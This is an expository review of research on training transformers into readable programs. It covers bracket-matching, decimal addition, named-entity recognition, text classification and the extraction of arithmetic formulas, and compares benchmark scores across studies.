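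There was little reason to expect more depth to help with Dyck-1. The six-layer reference program uses the same bracket-matching construction as the Dyck-2 program, but Dyck-1 only requires tracking the balance of opening and closing brackets. The two-layer solution fits in every network in the search with at least two layers and four heads per layer. As with reversal, training did not find the small correct program.

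### Longer strings

Oosterlaar and colleagues trained each program on bracket strings of one fixed length between 10 and 40, then tested it on strings twice as long. The programs did relatively well, and better when the training strings were longer. The researchers suggest that the algorithm for this task may be easier to learn than those for other tasks, but that the fixed length could also have an effect.

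Some of the improvement could also come from the distribution of labels. Longer random strings are more likely to contain an unmatched closing bracket, so the share of F labels in random Dyck-1 strings rises from about 73% at length 20 to about 84% at length 80. Sequence accuracy would have been more informative, but the students measured only token accuracy.

### Two recorded failures

Lee and colleagues found failures in both of their best programs at the length used in training, and confirmed them by running the extracted code. In the Dyck-1 example, the balance is negative at the end of the string, but the program misses the violation and labels the last prefix P.

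In the Dyck-2 example, the program correctly outputs F at position 8, where a closing brace meets an open parenthesis, but outputs P at the next position, as if the string had become valid again. This can happen because the classifier adds up its scores separately at each position. Nothing in the architecture forces an F to persist, so the program has to carry the evidence forward and give it enough weight every time. The gap at position 3 in the 2023 circuit could produce the same kind of error if no other component filled it.

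One extra line of ordinary code that kept every label at F after the first F would fix the Dyck-2 example but not the Dyck-1 example. Lee and colleagues describe only one case of each failure, so it is unclear how common either kind is. For Dyck-1, an exhaustive check would answer this with 32,768 inputs, about a tenth of the number they ran for the histogram.

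## Adding decimal numbers

Addition has the fewest possible inputs of the nine tasks, but the best program from Lee and colleagues' search gets fewer than 3% of sums entirely right. Changes to the data, networks and training length raised this to 76%. One of their addition runs also shows how much accuracy a soft model can lose when it is converted to code.

### The task and its hint letters

Oosterlaar and colleagues added this task to the benchmark. The input is two numbers of one or two digits with a plus sign between them. The program writes the sum from left to right, one digit per position, and fills any leftover positions. For 9 + 99, this looks as follows:

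| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | start marker | 9 | + | 9 | 9 |
| Correct output | – | 1 | 0 | 8 | filler |

The program computes all positions at once, so it can't use one answer digit to work out the next. Leading zeros count, so `01` and `1` are separate inputs. Each number therefore has 110 possible forms, which gives 12,100 inputs.

In a second version of the task, a letter precedes each digit. The idea comes from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023), a study of which tasks transformers can learn to solve on inputs longer than those in training. As Oosterlaar and colleagues describe it, digits with the same place value share a letter, so 31 + 456 becomes `b3c1+a4b5c6`, and a program can match digits by their letters. In Lee and colleagues' version, the letters restart from `a` in each number, so the same input would be `a3b1+a4b5c6`, where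 the two units digits have different letters. These letters match the place values only when both numbers have the same number of digits.

The example generator originally treated each sum as a single token and limited the second number to one digit, so a program only had to choose among 109 possible sums for 1,100 inputs and never had to place separate digits. Lee and colleagues corrected the generator and also scored the answers differently, so their results can't be compared with the 2024 ones. In the earlier study, larger networks did better without hints than with them. Lee and colleagues found the opposite, but either the new data or the different letters could explain this.

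### Carries and depth

To get a column right, a program has to know whether a carry arrives from the column to its right. A column that sums to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and a column that sums to 8 or less never does. A column that sums to 9 passes on whatever it receives. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, give the example 445 + 555:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
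|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Second number | | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Column sum | | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first number were 444, no column would produce a carry and the answer would be 999. Changing a digit in the last column can therefore change every digit of the answer. The one-layer transformer that Quirke and Barez studied was accurate on most five-digit sums but unreliable on sums where a carry passes through a chain of columns.

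A person can work through any number of columns from right to left, but a transformer program has a fixed number of layers, each of which handles all columns at the same time. A carry that moves one column per layer can therefore move no more columns than the program has layers. The reference program by Lee and colleagues moves carries this way and needs $n+2$ layers for $n$-digit numbers. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) avoid this limit in ordinary transformers by running the same block repeatedly, $n+1$ times for $n$-digit binary numbers.

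A program could use far fewer than $n+2$ layers on long numbers, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that $n+2$ are necessary. A program can treat two neighboring columns as one block. If the left column sums to 9, the block behaves like its right column, and otherwise like its left. One layer can form blocks of two columns, the next blocks of four, and so on, so the depth only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. Ordinary transformers can also add numbers with few layers. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained six two-layer networks on three-digit addition, and all reached perfect accuracy, including on consecutive carries. They too produced all answer digits at once, but their numbers had a fixed width, and they had none of the restrictions of transformer programs.

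For two-digit numbers, $n+2$ is only four, the depth of the deepest networks in the search. Positioning the answer may be a more serious difficulty. The sum 45 + 54 requires 9, 9 and filler at the first three positions, while 46 + 54 requires 1, 0 and 0, so the program has to know whether there is a hundreds digit before it can place any digit. The reference program avoids this problem because its inputs always have $n$ digits and its answers $n+1$, with leading zeros if necessary. It therefore doesn't prove that a correct program for the benchmark's variable format fits in the networks that Lee and colleagues trained.

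### Scores and remaining errors

These are the accuracies that Lee and colleagues report for selected models:

| Training | Addition, token | Addition, sequence | With hints, token | With hints, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best from search | 75.12% | 2.73% | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Rebalanced lengths | – | 58.48% | – | 65.20% |
| Final recipe | 94.09% | 76.30% | 97.84% | 84.22% |

Without hints, three of the five baseline seeds got no whole answer right. With hints, the seeds ranged from 24.0% to 39.7%.

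The baseline's token accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the scored positions contain filler. A program could reach that score by getting all the filler and only half of the digits right. In the version with hints, the answer's letters are also scored, and they are easy to predict because the first is always `a` and the second, if there is one, is always `b`.

The rebalancing changed how often each combination of lengths occurs:

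| Digits in the two numbers | Share of all possible inputs | Share in the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One and one | 0.8% | 25% |
| One and two | 8.3% | 10% |
| Two and one | 8.3% | 10% |
| Two and two | 82.6% | 55% |

This gives the network more practice on short sums, but it probably also makes the test easier. If the test inputs follow the same mix, a program that can only add single digits gets 25% of them right. The recipe also calls for 50,000 examples from a range of at most 12,100 inputs, so inputs repeat, and it does not keep training and test inputs apart. Most of the test inputs therefore probably appeared in training, yet the final program still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

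Several other changes make it impossible to say how much the new mix of lengths contributed:

- Both rebalanced runs requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000.
- In the version without hints, the number of possible values per variable rose from 13 to 16.
- The final recipes used 24 attention heads per layer instead of 16. Without hints, the number of lookup tables per layer also rose from two to eight.
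- The final run without hints lasted 150 epochs and the one with hints lasted 500, compared with 250 before.

Ordinary transformers provide better evidence that the choice of examples matters. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained a 57-parameter network to add ten-digit numbers, writing one digit at a time from the units, and it got all 10,010 test sums right. Only about one seed in ten had succeeded with an earlier 75-parameter version. They then trained a 74-parameter version with a much larger share of sums with many carries early in training, phasing these out on a fixed schedule, and all three seeds succeeded. Lee and colleagues' final recipes rebalance lengths, which does not ensure that difficult carries are common.

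The final program without hints returns 31 for 19 + 22. The units digit is right, but the tens digit leaves out the carry. With hints, the final program returns 107 for 9 + 99. The carries are right, since the answer starts with 10. The error is in the units digit, which never receives a carry, so carrying doesn't explain every mistake. The program without hints also fails on at least one sum of two single digits, although only 100 such inputs exist and they made up about a quarter of its training examples.

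Lee and colleagues also tested two changes to training, using three-layer networks and a separate data format with a balanced mix of carries. Position coupling, which gives digits of the same place value a shared position label, had a mean token accuracy of 90.87%, compared with 91.61% without it. Entropy regularization, which penalizes the network for spreading probability across several choices, reached a mean of 93.03%, but with twice as many epochs and more data. It raised accuracy for three seeds and lowered it for two, including the previous best. Both differences in the mean are smaller than the usual variation between seeds.

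### What is lost between the soft model and the code

In a network with four layers of 24 heads and eight lookup tables, Lee and colleagues followed one seed through 500 epochs of training:

| Model | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| Soft model at epoch 71 | 90.50% |
| Program extracted at epoch 71 | 14.16% |
| End of the run, epoch 500 | 56.12% |

The 14.16% comes from a test on 5,000 examples, and the drop happened without further training. At epoch 71, the options that extraction discards still mattered a lot. If the temperature fell from 3.0 to 0.01 by a constant ratio over the 500 epochs, it was still about 1.3 by then. Ignoring the random noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 would then have weights of 68% and 32%. Other networks that turn soft choices into discrete ones behave similarly. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), the gap between the soft and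 hard versions of an image classifier was substantial early in training and very small near the end. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap in their Discrete Transformer closed only after the soft model had learned its task.

Continued training let the addition network adapt to sharper choices, so it finished far above 14.16%, though still 34 points below the soft model's 90.50%. As on the double histogram, a high soft peak did not predict a good program. The seed with the best final score in this study, 69.60%, did not have the highest peak.

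A mixture can do well where each single choice fails because the mixture can contain more information. Suppose a head helps determine whether the units column of 19 + 22 produces a carry. While its choices are soft, it can give half its weight to the 9 and half to the 2. Its output then contains both digits, and a later component can learn that this combination produces a carry. Once the head has to copy a single digit, it might output only the 9. The later component then can't determine whether there is a carry, because a 9 produces one with a 2 but not with a 0. The program could answer 31, as in the recorded error, although Lee and colleagues do not trace that error to this cause.

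A hard program can solve this problem with two heads that each copy one digit and a lookup table that takes both as input. However, training does little to push the network toward this arrangement while the mixture works. When the temperature falls, several components have to change at once, and training may not reach the arrangement.

Extraction can also go wrong when the right choice is available. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example from networks whose units each learn to be one logic gate. One unit gives a weight of 0.4 to "output A", 0.3 to "output B" and 0.3 to "A or B":

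| Inputs A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| "A or B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Output A" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture behaves most like "A or B", but extraction selects "output A" because that gate has the largest single weight. The extracted gate is wrong when A is 0 and B is 1.

Waiting until every choice is nearly certain does not guarantee a good result either. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves that a soft network can be optimal, with almost all of each unit's weight on one gate, while keeping only each unit's top gate still gives a network clearly worse than the best discrete one. The proof uses networks with more and more units, in which the small weights left on other gates can add up to a large effect. The addition network also has many choices. With 16 possible values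 per variable, there are about 1,900 in its heads and tables, not counting the contents of the tables.

In Gerlach's image classification experiments, a unit's uncertainty poorly predicted how much the loss would change if the unit's top choice became final. An estimate based on the gradient of the loss was much more accurate. Gerlach therefore proposes making a choice final only when this estimate repeatedly predicts a lower loss, while the rest of the network continues to train and can adapt. Entropy regularization rewards certainty whether or not the choice is good, which may be why it improved addition with some seeds and harmed it with others.

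## Named-entity recognition and text classification

Unlike the tasks so far, ordinary text has no rule that gives the right answer for any input, so a program has to learn from examples that people have labeled. On five language datasets, transformer programs do about as well as small standard transformers, and sometimes better. However, two of these datasets require little more than counting words, and pretrained models score about 18 points higher at finding names.

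### Encoding 10,000 words

On the algorithmic tasks, variables have at most 16 possible values, far too few for English words. Friedman and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common words and replaced all others with a single "unknown" token. Even this vocabulary is too large for a predicate, because its table, with a row and a column for each word, would have 100 million entries.

The network therefore encodes each word as several categorical variables, each with few possible values. The best program for finding names has four such variables with 32 values each, so its predicates need only 32 × 32 tables.

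Each variable sorts the vocabulary into 32 classes, and training determines which class each word belongs to. Training starts from GloVe vectors, lists of 300 numbers that summarize how words occur in a large collection of web text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so "France" and "Spain" are probably close together before training begins. In the finished program, one of the four variables includes these classes:

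| Class | Most common words |
|---|---|
| 1 | the unknown token, Johnson, Morris, Service |
| 3 | at, AT, In, Saturday, match, At |
| 5 | during, leader, quoted, manager, came |
| 6 | Akram, TORONTO, BALTIMORE, BOSTON |
| 9 | Australia, France, Spain, England |

Class 9 clearly contains countries, while class 5 is hard to name. The unknown token shares a class with surnames, perhaps because many rare words in news reports are names.

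Four variables with 32 values each allow about a million combinations, enough to give every word its own code. But an attention head reads only one variable, so it can't distinguish between words that share a value of that variable, about 300 words per value on average. The classifier adds up contributions from all four variables. For each possible answer, it has 4 × 32 = 128 weights for the current word, while a table with a separate entry for each word would have 10,000. Evidence about common words therefore carries over to rare words that share values with them, but exceptions are harder to learn.

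### Finding names in news reports

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and identifying their types. The CoNLL-2003 dataset, a standard test for English, consists of Reuters news reports with four types: persons (PER), organizations (ORG), locations (LOC) and miscellaneous names (MISC). The program gives each word a tag. "B" marks the first word of a name, "I" marks any further words, and "O" marks words outside names:

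| Word | Johnson | flew | to | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | I-LOC |

Most words are not part of a name, so a program that always answered O would still tag most words correctly. The standard scores therefore count whole names. A predicted name is correct only if its type and both its boundaries are right. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted names that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of actual names that the program finds. F1 combines the two:

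$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a program tags only "York" as a location in the example above, it has made one wrong prediction and missed one name.

The dataset has 14,041 training sentences and 3,453 test sentences, but Friedman and colleagues left out those with more than about 30 words because the position variable has 32 values and the start and end markers take up two of them. They also replaced each run of digits with `#`, so 19.99 became `#.#`. They used only categorical heads, so the program has no built-in way to count.

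The hyperparameter search for the program covered 54 configurations with different numbers of layers, heads, word variables and training epochs, each run with three seeds. The best program has two layers, each with eight heads and one lookup table. The standard transformer also started from GloVe vectors. Its search covered 18 configurations with three seeds each, but could use the best checkpoint from each run.

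The simplest baseline gives each word its most common tag in the training data. Lai-Dang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of network and added their own version of the method, which changes the annealing and the attention heads.

| Study | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Most common tag of each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
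| Friedman and colleagues | Transformer program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Standard transformer | 71.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Transformer program | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Modified method | 77.2 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

For every 100 names in the test sentences, the 2023 program marks about 89 and gets 72 right. The lookup marks about 67 and gets 55 right. The program therefore finds 17 more names but marks about five more false ones. Its advantage over the standard transformer also comes almost entirely from recall.

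The two studies' scores for the original program are close, at 76.1 and 75.8, unlike their scores for the double histogram. The modified method scores slightly lower but shortens the program from 991 counted rules to 916.

Neither study reports the share of sentences with every tag correct. Lai-Dang and colleagues give a word accuracy of 94.2% for the original program and an average sentence length of 20 words. If errors were independent, about 30% of 20-word sentences would have no errors. The true share is probably higher because a single misread name can produce several wrong tags in the same sentence.

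Lee and colleagues retested only the algorithmic tasks, and their strictest methods would not work here. This vocabulary allows $10^{120}$ sequences of 30 words, which is too many to run, and no one can write a correct reference program because there is no complete rule for what counts as a name.

### Telling places from organizations

Place names and organization names are easy to confuse, partly because a city and its sports team often share a name. To find out how the program distinguishes them, Friedman and colleagues compared the classifier's weights for the tags B-LOC and B-ORG and listed the features with the largest differences. Many of these features are word classes, which favor one tag regardless of context. Others are positions in the sentence or the outputs of attention heads.

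One of these heads copies a word class from the previous position. It uses the same `one_back` rule as the programs for the letter-and-number lookup and Dyck-2, which copy a token instead of a class:

```
previous_class = aggregate(
    select_closest(positions, positions, one_back), word_class)
```

The table of classes above shows the variable `word_class`. If the copied class is 3, which includes "at" and "In", the classifier raises the score for a location.

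In a sports schedule line such as "TORONTO AT BOSTON", both cities belong to class 6, so this variable alone can't distinguish them. At "BOSTON", the head copies class 3 from "AT", which favors reading "BOSTON" as a location. "TORONTO" has no preposition before it, so it could more plausibly be the name of the visiting team.

The clue is imperfect because class 3 also contains "Saturday" and "match". In "On Saturday Boston won", the head copies class 3 to "Boston", which favors the location label even though "Boston" refers to a team. Other features have to outweigh this one for the model to label the word correctly.

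The program has 23 variables: four for the word, one for its position, 16 from attention heads and two from lookup tables. Each variable adds a weight to the score of every tag. A person can understand each variable separately, but the answer depends on all of them together. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a program is a collection of understandable features rather than a single understandable algorithm.

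The classifier also scores each word separately, as it does on the bracket tasks, so it can continue a name that it never started, for example by tagging "York" as I-LOC after tagging "New" as O. Lai-Dang and colleagues list boundary errors in names like "New York City" as a common failure, along with type errors such as labeling "Apple Inc." a location. They suggest that some type errors occur because heads rely too much on nearby words, but do not report how often each kind of error occurs.

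### How much of the score comes from context?

The program scores ten points higher than the lookup, which handles each word in isolation. Friedman and colleagues take this as evidence that the program uses context. The copying head shows that it does, but context may not account for the whole difference.

The program has another advantage over the lookup because it starts from GloVe vectors. If a country appears only once in the training data, with an unusual tag, the lookup will repeat that tag. The program may instead place the country in the same class as "France" and "Spain" and tag it correctly without using the surrounding words. Neither study reports results for a program with the same word variables but no attention heads, which would separate the effect of the GloVe vectors from that of attention.

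Context must matter most for rare names, because all words outside the vocabulary become the same unknown token. The program has no access to their spelling, so it can distinguish a rare surname from the name of a small town only by the word's position and the words around it.

### Pretrained models

The standard transformers in these comparisons are small, with hidden vectors of at most 256 numbers in the 2023 search. Apart from the GloVe vectors, they learned everything from the labeled sentences. Most current systems instead start with a model already trained on a very large amount of text and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labeled examples.

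*NameTag 3* (Straková and Straka, 2025) reports an F1 of 94.09 on English CoNLL-2003 for a fine-tuned model with 355 million parameters, 18.0 points above the best transformer program. It lists 94.60 as the highest published score, which is 18.5 points above the program. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports 91.70 for a tagger based on BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, and 93.85 for a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters.

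Pretraining is more likely to be the main cause of the 18-point gap than the restrictions on transformer programs, since the small standard transformer has none of these restrictions and scored even lower. Pretrained models also usually split rare words into pieces, which preserves the spelling of unfamiliar names. The comparison is slightly inexact because the transformer programs were tested without the longest sentences, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

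Pretraining alone does not guarantee a high score. Straková and Straka also prompted the language model DeepSeek R1 70B without fine-tuning it. It scored 67.97 with no examples and 74.00 with five, both below the transformer program's score. These scores are weak evidence of the models' general ability, because the program had learned the dataset's labeling conventions from thousands of sentences. Scores also depend heavily on the prompting method. Zhan and colleagues list scores of about 90 for GPT-3, an older model, from a study that used more elaborate prompts.

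### Classifying questions, reviews and news

In text classification, the program gives one label to a whole text. Friedman and colleagues used four datasets:

- TREC sorts questions into six types according to the answer they ask for, such as a number or a location.
- MR sorts movie reviews into positive and negative.
- Subj sorts sentences into subjective and objective.
- AG News sorts news texts into four topics.

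The vocabulary again has 10,000 words, and the maximum length is 64 words. Both kinds of network start from GloVe vectors. The researchers set aside a tenth of the training data, tried several sizes and training settings with three seeds each, and chose the run that performed best on the held-out data.

The comparison also includes a bag-of-words naive Bayes classifier, which uses only word counts and ignores word order. It learns how typical each word is of each label and combines this evidence as if the words were independent. The table shows accuracy in percent.

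| Study | Model | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Bag of words | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Standard transformer | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Transformer program | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Standard transformer | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Transformer program | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
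| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Modified method | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

In 2023, the transformer program scored 3.0 points below the standard transformer on TREC, 0.9 below on AG News, and 0.7 above on each of the other two datasets. TREC has only 500 test questions, so the gap there is 15 questions, and chance could explain much of it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the standard transformer may make better use of the word vectors or may be easier to keep from overfitting (learning details of the training data that don't carry over to new texts).

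### Averaging over the words

To classify a text, both networks average the final features of all its words and pass the result to the classifier. Because the classifier only adds up weighted features, this is the same as scoring each word and averaging the scores. For a text of $N$ words, label $c$ gets

$$b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_c(i),$$

where $b_c$ is a constant and $s_c(i)$ is the total weight that the features at position $i$ give to the label.

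Without attention heads or lookup tables, the classifier would be close to a bag-of-words model. Averaging a word variable gives the share of words in each class, regardless of their order. Averaging the position variable adds only the length of the text, since every position occurs once. Word order can therefore affect the result only if a head or table first combines a word with its position or with other words.

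On MR and Subj, the program scores only 0.1 and 0.4 points above the bag of words, and the standard transformer scores slightly below the bag of words. These small networks therefore gained little or nothing from word order. A better model might gain more, since word order can matter in a review. For example, "funny, not boring" and "boring, not funny" contain the same words but have opposite meanings.

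The program's lead over the bag of words is larger on AG News, at 1.2 points, and largest on TREC, at 10.8. As in named-entity recognition, part of these leads may come from the GloVe vectors. A stronger classifier than naive Bayes might also do better with the same word counts. The TREC score therefore only suggests that the program uses word order, and the code is more direct evidence.

### How a program recognizes a question about numbers

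Friedman and colleagues examine a question that begins with "how many people" and later contains "world". The program correctly classifies it as asking for a number. The first three words support this label most strongly, but most of the other words also support it, including "world". The support from "world" is surprising because its word variables favor a location.

Part of the support at "world" comes from a second-layer head that copies a word class from near the start of the question. With plainer names, its main rules are:

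```
def early_position(class_c, key_pos):
    if class_c in {0, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 13}:
        return key_pos == 1
    if class_c in {1, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14}:
        return key_pos == 4
    # other classes: position 2 or 5

early_class = aggregate(
    select_closest(positions, class_c, early_position), class_a)
```

Here `class_a` and `class_c` are two of the variables that encode each word. The head uses the current word's value of `class_c` to choose a position, usually the first or fourth, and copies the value of `class_a` from there. When the current word is "world", it copies a 7. Words with a `class_a` value of 7 include "how", "when", "year", "time" and "date", which are common in questions about numbers, so the classifier raises the score for the label given to those questions.

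Averaging the features in a ten-word question gives those at the first word only a tenth of the weight, even though the first word often determines the type of question. The head partly makes up for this by copying the first word's class to other positions, which gives it more influence. A bag of words can't do this because it doesn't record which word came first.

The copied class is only a partial clue to the kind of question, because "How do magnets work?" also begins with "how" but asks for an explanation. Other features have to separate the two kinds. The printed rules cover only 16 word classes, while the stated setting for these experiments is 64 values per variable, so the example may come from a smaller program than the one that scored 85.6%.

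### Much shorter programs

In the 2025 study, the modified method did not improve accuracy overall. It scored 0.8 points higher than the original program on MR but lower on the other three datasets, with the largest drop, 1.9 points, on Subj. Its main benefit was shorter code, by the study's count of active rules:

| Method | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,520 | 3,972 | 3,065 | 1,881 |
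| Modified | 827 | 773 | 1,954 | 1,790 |

On TREC, the number of rules fell by 85%, the largest reduction that Lai-Dang and colleagues report on any task, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, or three questions. On AG News, the number of rules fell by only 5%. They do not give the network sizes for these counts, so some of the modified method's advantage may come from using a smaller network rather than from simpler rules in a network of the same size.

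The counts also omit much of what a reader would need, including the table that assigns words to classes. A rule such as "if the previous word is in class 3" means little without that table. In the 2023 program that finds names, the table has 40,000 entries, one for each of four variables for each of 10,000 words. The classifier has about 6,600 more numbers, one for each combination of 23 variables, 32 values and nine tags.

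### Are the programs on par with standard transformers?

Friedman and colleagues describe the programs as on par with standard transformers of comparable size, and their language results support this. The program scores 5.6 points higher than the transformer on named-entity recognition and within 3 points of it, in either direction, on the four text classification datasets.

In the 2025 study, the original program beats the standard transformer on all five datasets, largely because the standard transformer scored 1.3 to 5.2 points lower than in 2023, while the program's scores fell by at most 1.4. Lai-Dang and colleagues do not explain the weaker baseline. Their standard transformer's F1 of 66.6 on named-entity recognition barely exceeds the 66.2 of the 2023 word lookup, so beating it is a small achievement. The 2023 comparison is more informative because both kinds of network scored higher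 that year on every dataset.

Matching the standard transformer on MR and Subj also shows almost nothing about how much the restrictions hurt performance, because counting words works just as well on these datasets. TREC is a better test, and there the standard transformer did better than the transformer program in 2023 and slightly worse in 2025.

Named-entity recognition is the strongest result for transformer programs, which clearly outperformed standard transformers in both studies. Their restrictions may help, because having to sort words into a few classes could prevent a program from memorizing the training sentences. A standard transformer doesn't have this restriction, so it can overfit more easily. Neither study tests this explanation, and it conflicts with the suggestion that standard transformers are easier to keep from overfitting on TREC. Alternatively, the standard transformer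 may have been poorly tuned for this task.

### Translation, language modeling and question answering

No one appears to have published a learned transformer program for translation, language modeling or question answering. The program for TREC classifies questions but does not answer them.

The current design cannot translate text because it produces either one output for each input position or one for the whole text, and a translation can differ in length from the original. Lai-Dang and colleagues give the example of "Hello world", which has two words in English but three in French, "Bonjour le monde". They argue that translation and summarization would require a decoder, a component that generates the output word by word, and that keeping the decoder readable would be a major challenge.

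Language modeling, or predicting the next word of a text, seems closer to what the design can already do. A mask can hide later positions, as on the bracket tasks, and the classifier could choose the next word. But if the program that finds names had to choose among 10,000 words instead of nine tags, its classifier would grow from about 6,600 weights to more than seven million. A language model would also need far more varied rules than a tagger, and short programs are already hard to find by training, even for much simpler tasks.

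The closest related work uses other methods:

- *Translation with logic gates.* *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes a network of learned logic gates that translates English into German. Its soft version scored 5.00 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. After each choice became discrete, the score fell to 4.39, below the 4.59 of a simple recurrent network. All three scores are very low.
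- *Rules from a language model.* Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, worked in the opposite direction and looked for rules in GPT-2 small, an existing language model. One rule predicts "English" when a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks". About 100 rules of this kind give a good description of most of the features they studied, but the fit is worse in later layers. The rules approximate parts of the model and do not replace it.
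- *A program written by hand.* *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a RASP program that converts English sentences into logical formulas. A person wrote its rules, so it shows what such a program can express but not what training can find.

Bakalova and colleagues' method recovers RASP programs from ordinary transformers trained on synthetic tasks, but they leave open whether language models contain similar programs. They consider it plausible that language models use separate small programs for different subtasks, but this is untested.

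## Recovering arithmetic and physical formulas

The only numbers transformer programs compute are counts and sums of counts, so they have no natural way to express a formula for, say, the position of a moving object. Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer carries ordinary numbers through the network instead. It yielded correct code for 20 of 24 integer tasks, but the code only approximates the trained network.

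### A network of plain numbers

Each variable in the Discrete Transformer holds one number at every position. As in a transformer program, each component reads a fixed set of variables and writes its result to a new variable.

An attention head copies a single number from the current position or an earlier one, instead of adding up several. It chooses the position by comparing numbers and accounting for the distance between positions. Small sub-networks do all the arithmetic, usually by reading two numbers and computing a third. The answer is a weighted sum of all the variables, so it can be any number rather than one of a fixed set of labels.

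Most of the networks have only one or two layers, each with two or three heads and as many sub-networks. Zhang and colleagues trained them on a million examples per task, usually with ten numbers in each input, lowering the temperature from 10 to 0.1.

### Fitting code to the network

The extraction method uses validation data to test whether each attention head always copies from the same distance, such as one position back, or copies the largest or smallest number in a window of recent positions. If either pattern fits often enough, the method adopts it as the head's rule. Some heads fit neither pattern, but Zhang and colleagues found that these had no real influence on the answers.

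For each sub-network, the method records many inputs and outputs and passes them to PySR, a symbolic regression tool. PySR generates formulas, varies the ones that fit best and searches for one that is short and accurate. The method then drops variables with very small weights in the final sum and works backward from the answer, replacing each remaining variable with its rule or formula.

Converting a transformer program is exact, but recovering a formula can't be, because a sub-network that reads two ordinary numbers has too many possible inputs to try them all. The formula is fitted to examples and may be wrong outside their range. However, a correct formula, such as "this number plus the previous one", works for numbers of any size.

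### Parity and maximum

The parity of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For the task of giving the parity of the current and previous bits, the extracted code amounts to this, with plainer names:

```
previous = one_back(current)

product = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) - 0.61

output = -0.56 * product + 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous
```

If $x$ is the current bit and $y$ the previous one, multiplying out and rounding gives

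$$x + y - 2xy.$$

There are only four possible inputs, so the formula is easy to check:

| $x$ | $y$ | Code with printed coefficients | $x+y-2xy$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.014 | 0 | 0 |

The small errors come from printing the coefficients to two decimals. With the full coefficients, the typical error is about one millionth.

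The larger of two numbers needs a different kind of formula, because no polynomial can switch between them. The extracted code uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

$$\max(x,y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x-y).$$

If $x$ is 7 and $y$ is 3, this gives 3 + 4 = 7. If $x$ is 3 and $y$ is 7, the second term is zero and the answer is again 7.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the sub-networks, so the model could no longer calculate this difference. It learned to solve the task with attention alone, by copying the larger of the last two numbers. The choice of components can therefore determine which algorithm the model learns.

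Larger networks learn redundant parts, such as several heads that all copy the previous number. The printed program for adding the last two numbers has 17 lines, but the largest networks in a test on three simple tasks produced programs of 102 to 123 lines.

### Comparison with recurrent networks

Most of the tasks come from the benchmark for MIPS, an earlier method for extracting code from recurrent networks, introduced in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024). A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. MIPS looks for a small network that learns the task perfectly, then tries to interpret its hidden states as bits or whole numbers. In binary addition, for example, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry. MIPS then searches for formulas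 that describe how the bits or numbers change at each step.

For the Discrete Transformer, Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies, with outputs rounded to the nearest integer:

| Group | Tasks | Accuracy of 1.00 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, including motion | 8 | 6 | Division by three (0.67), magnetic field (0.02) |
| Non-linear rules | 16 | 14 | Balanced parentheses (0.98), bit addition (0.99) |

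By their count, MIPS solves 21 of these 24 tasks, one more than the Discrete Transformer, because it also solves bit addition. (Two of the 21 are the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, which are not in the 2024 preprint's task list. Those scores may come from the version that Michaud and colleagues later published in the journal *Entropy*.)

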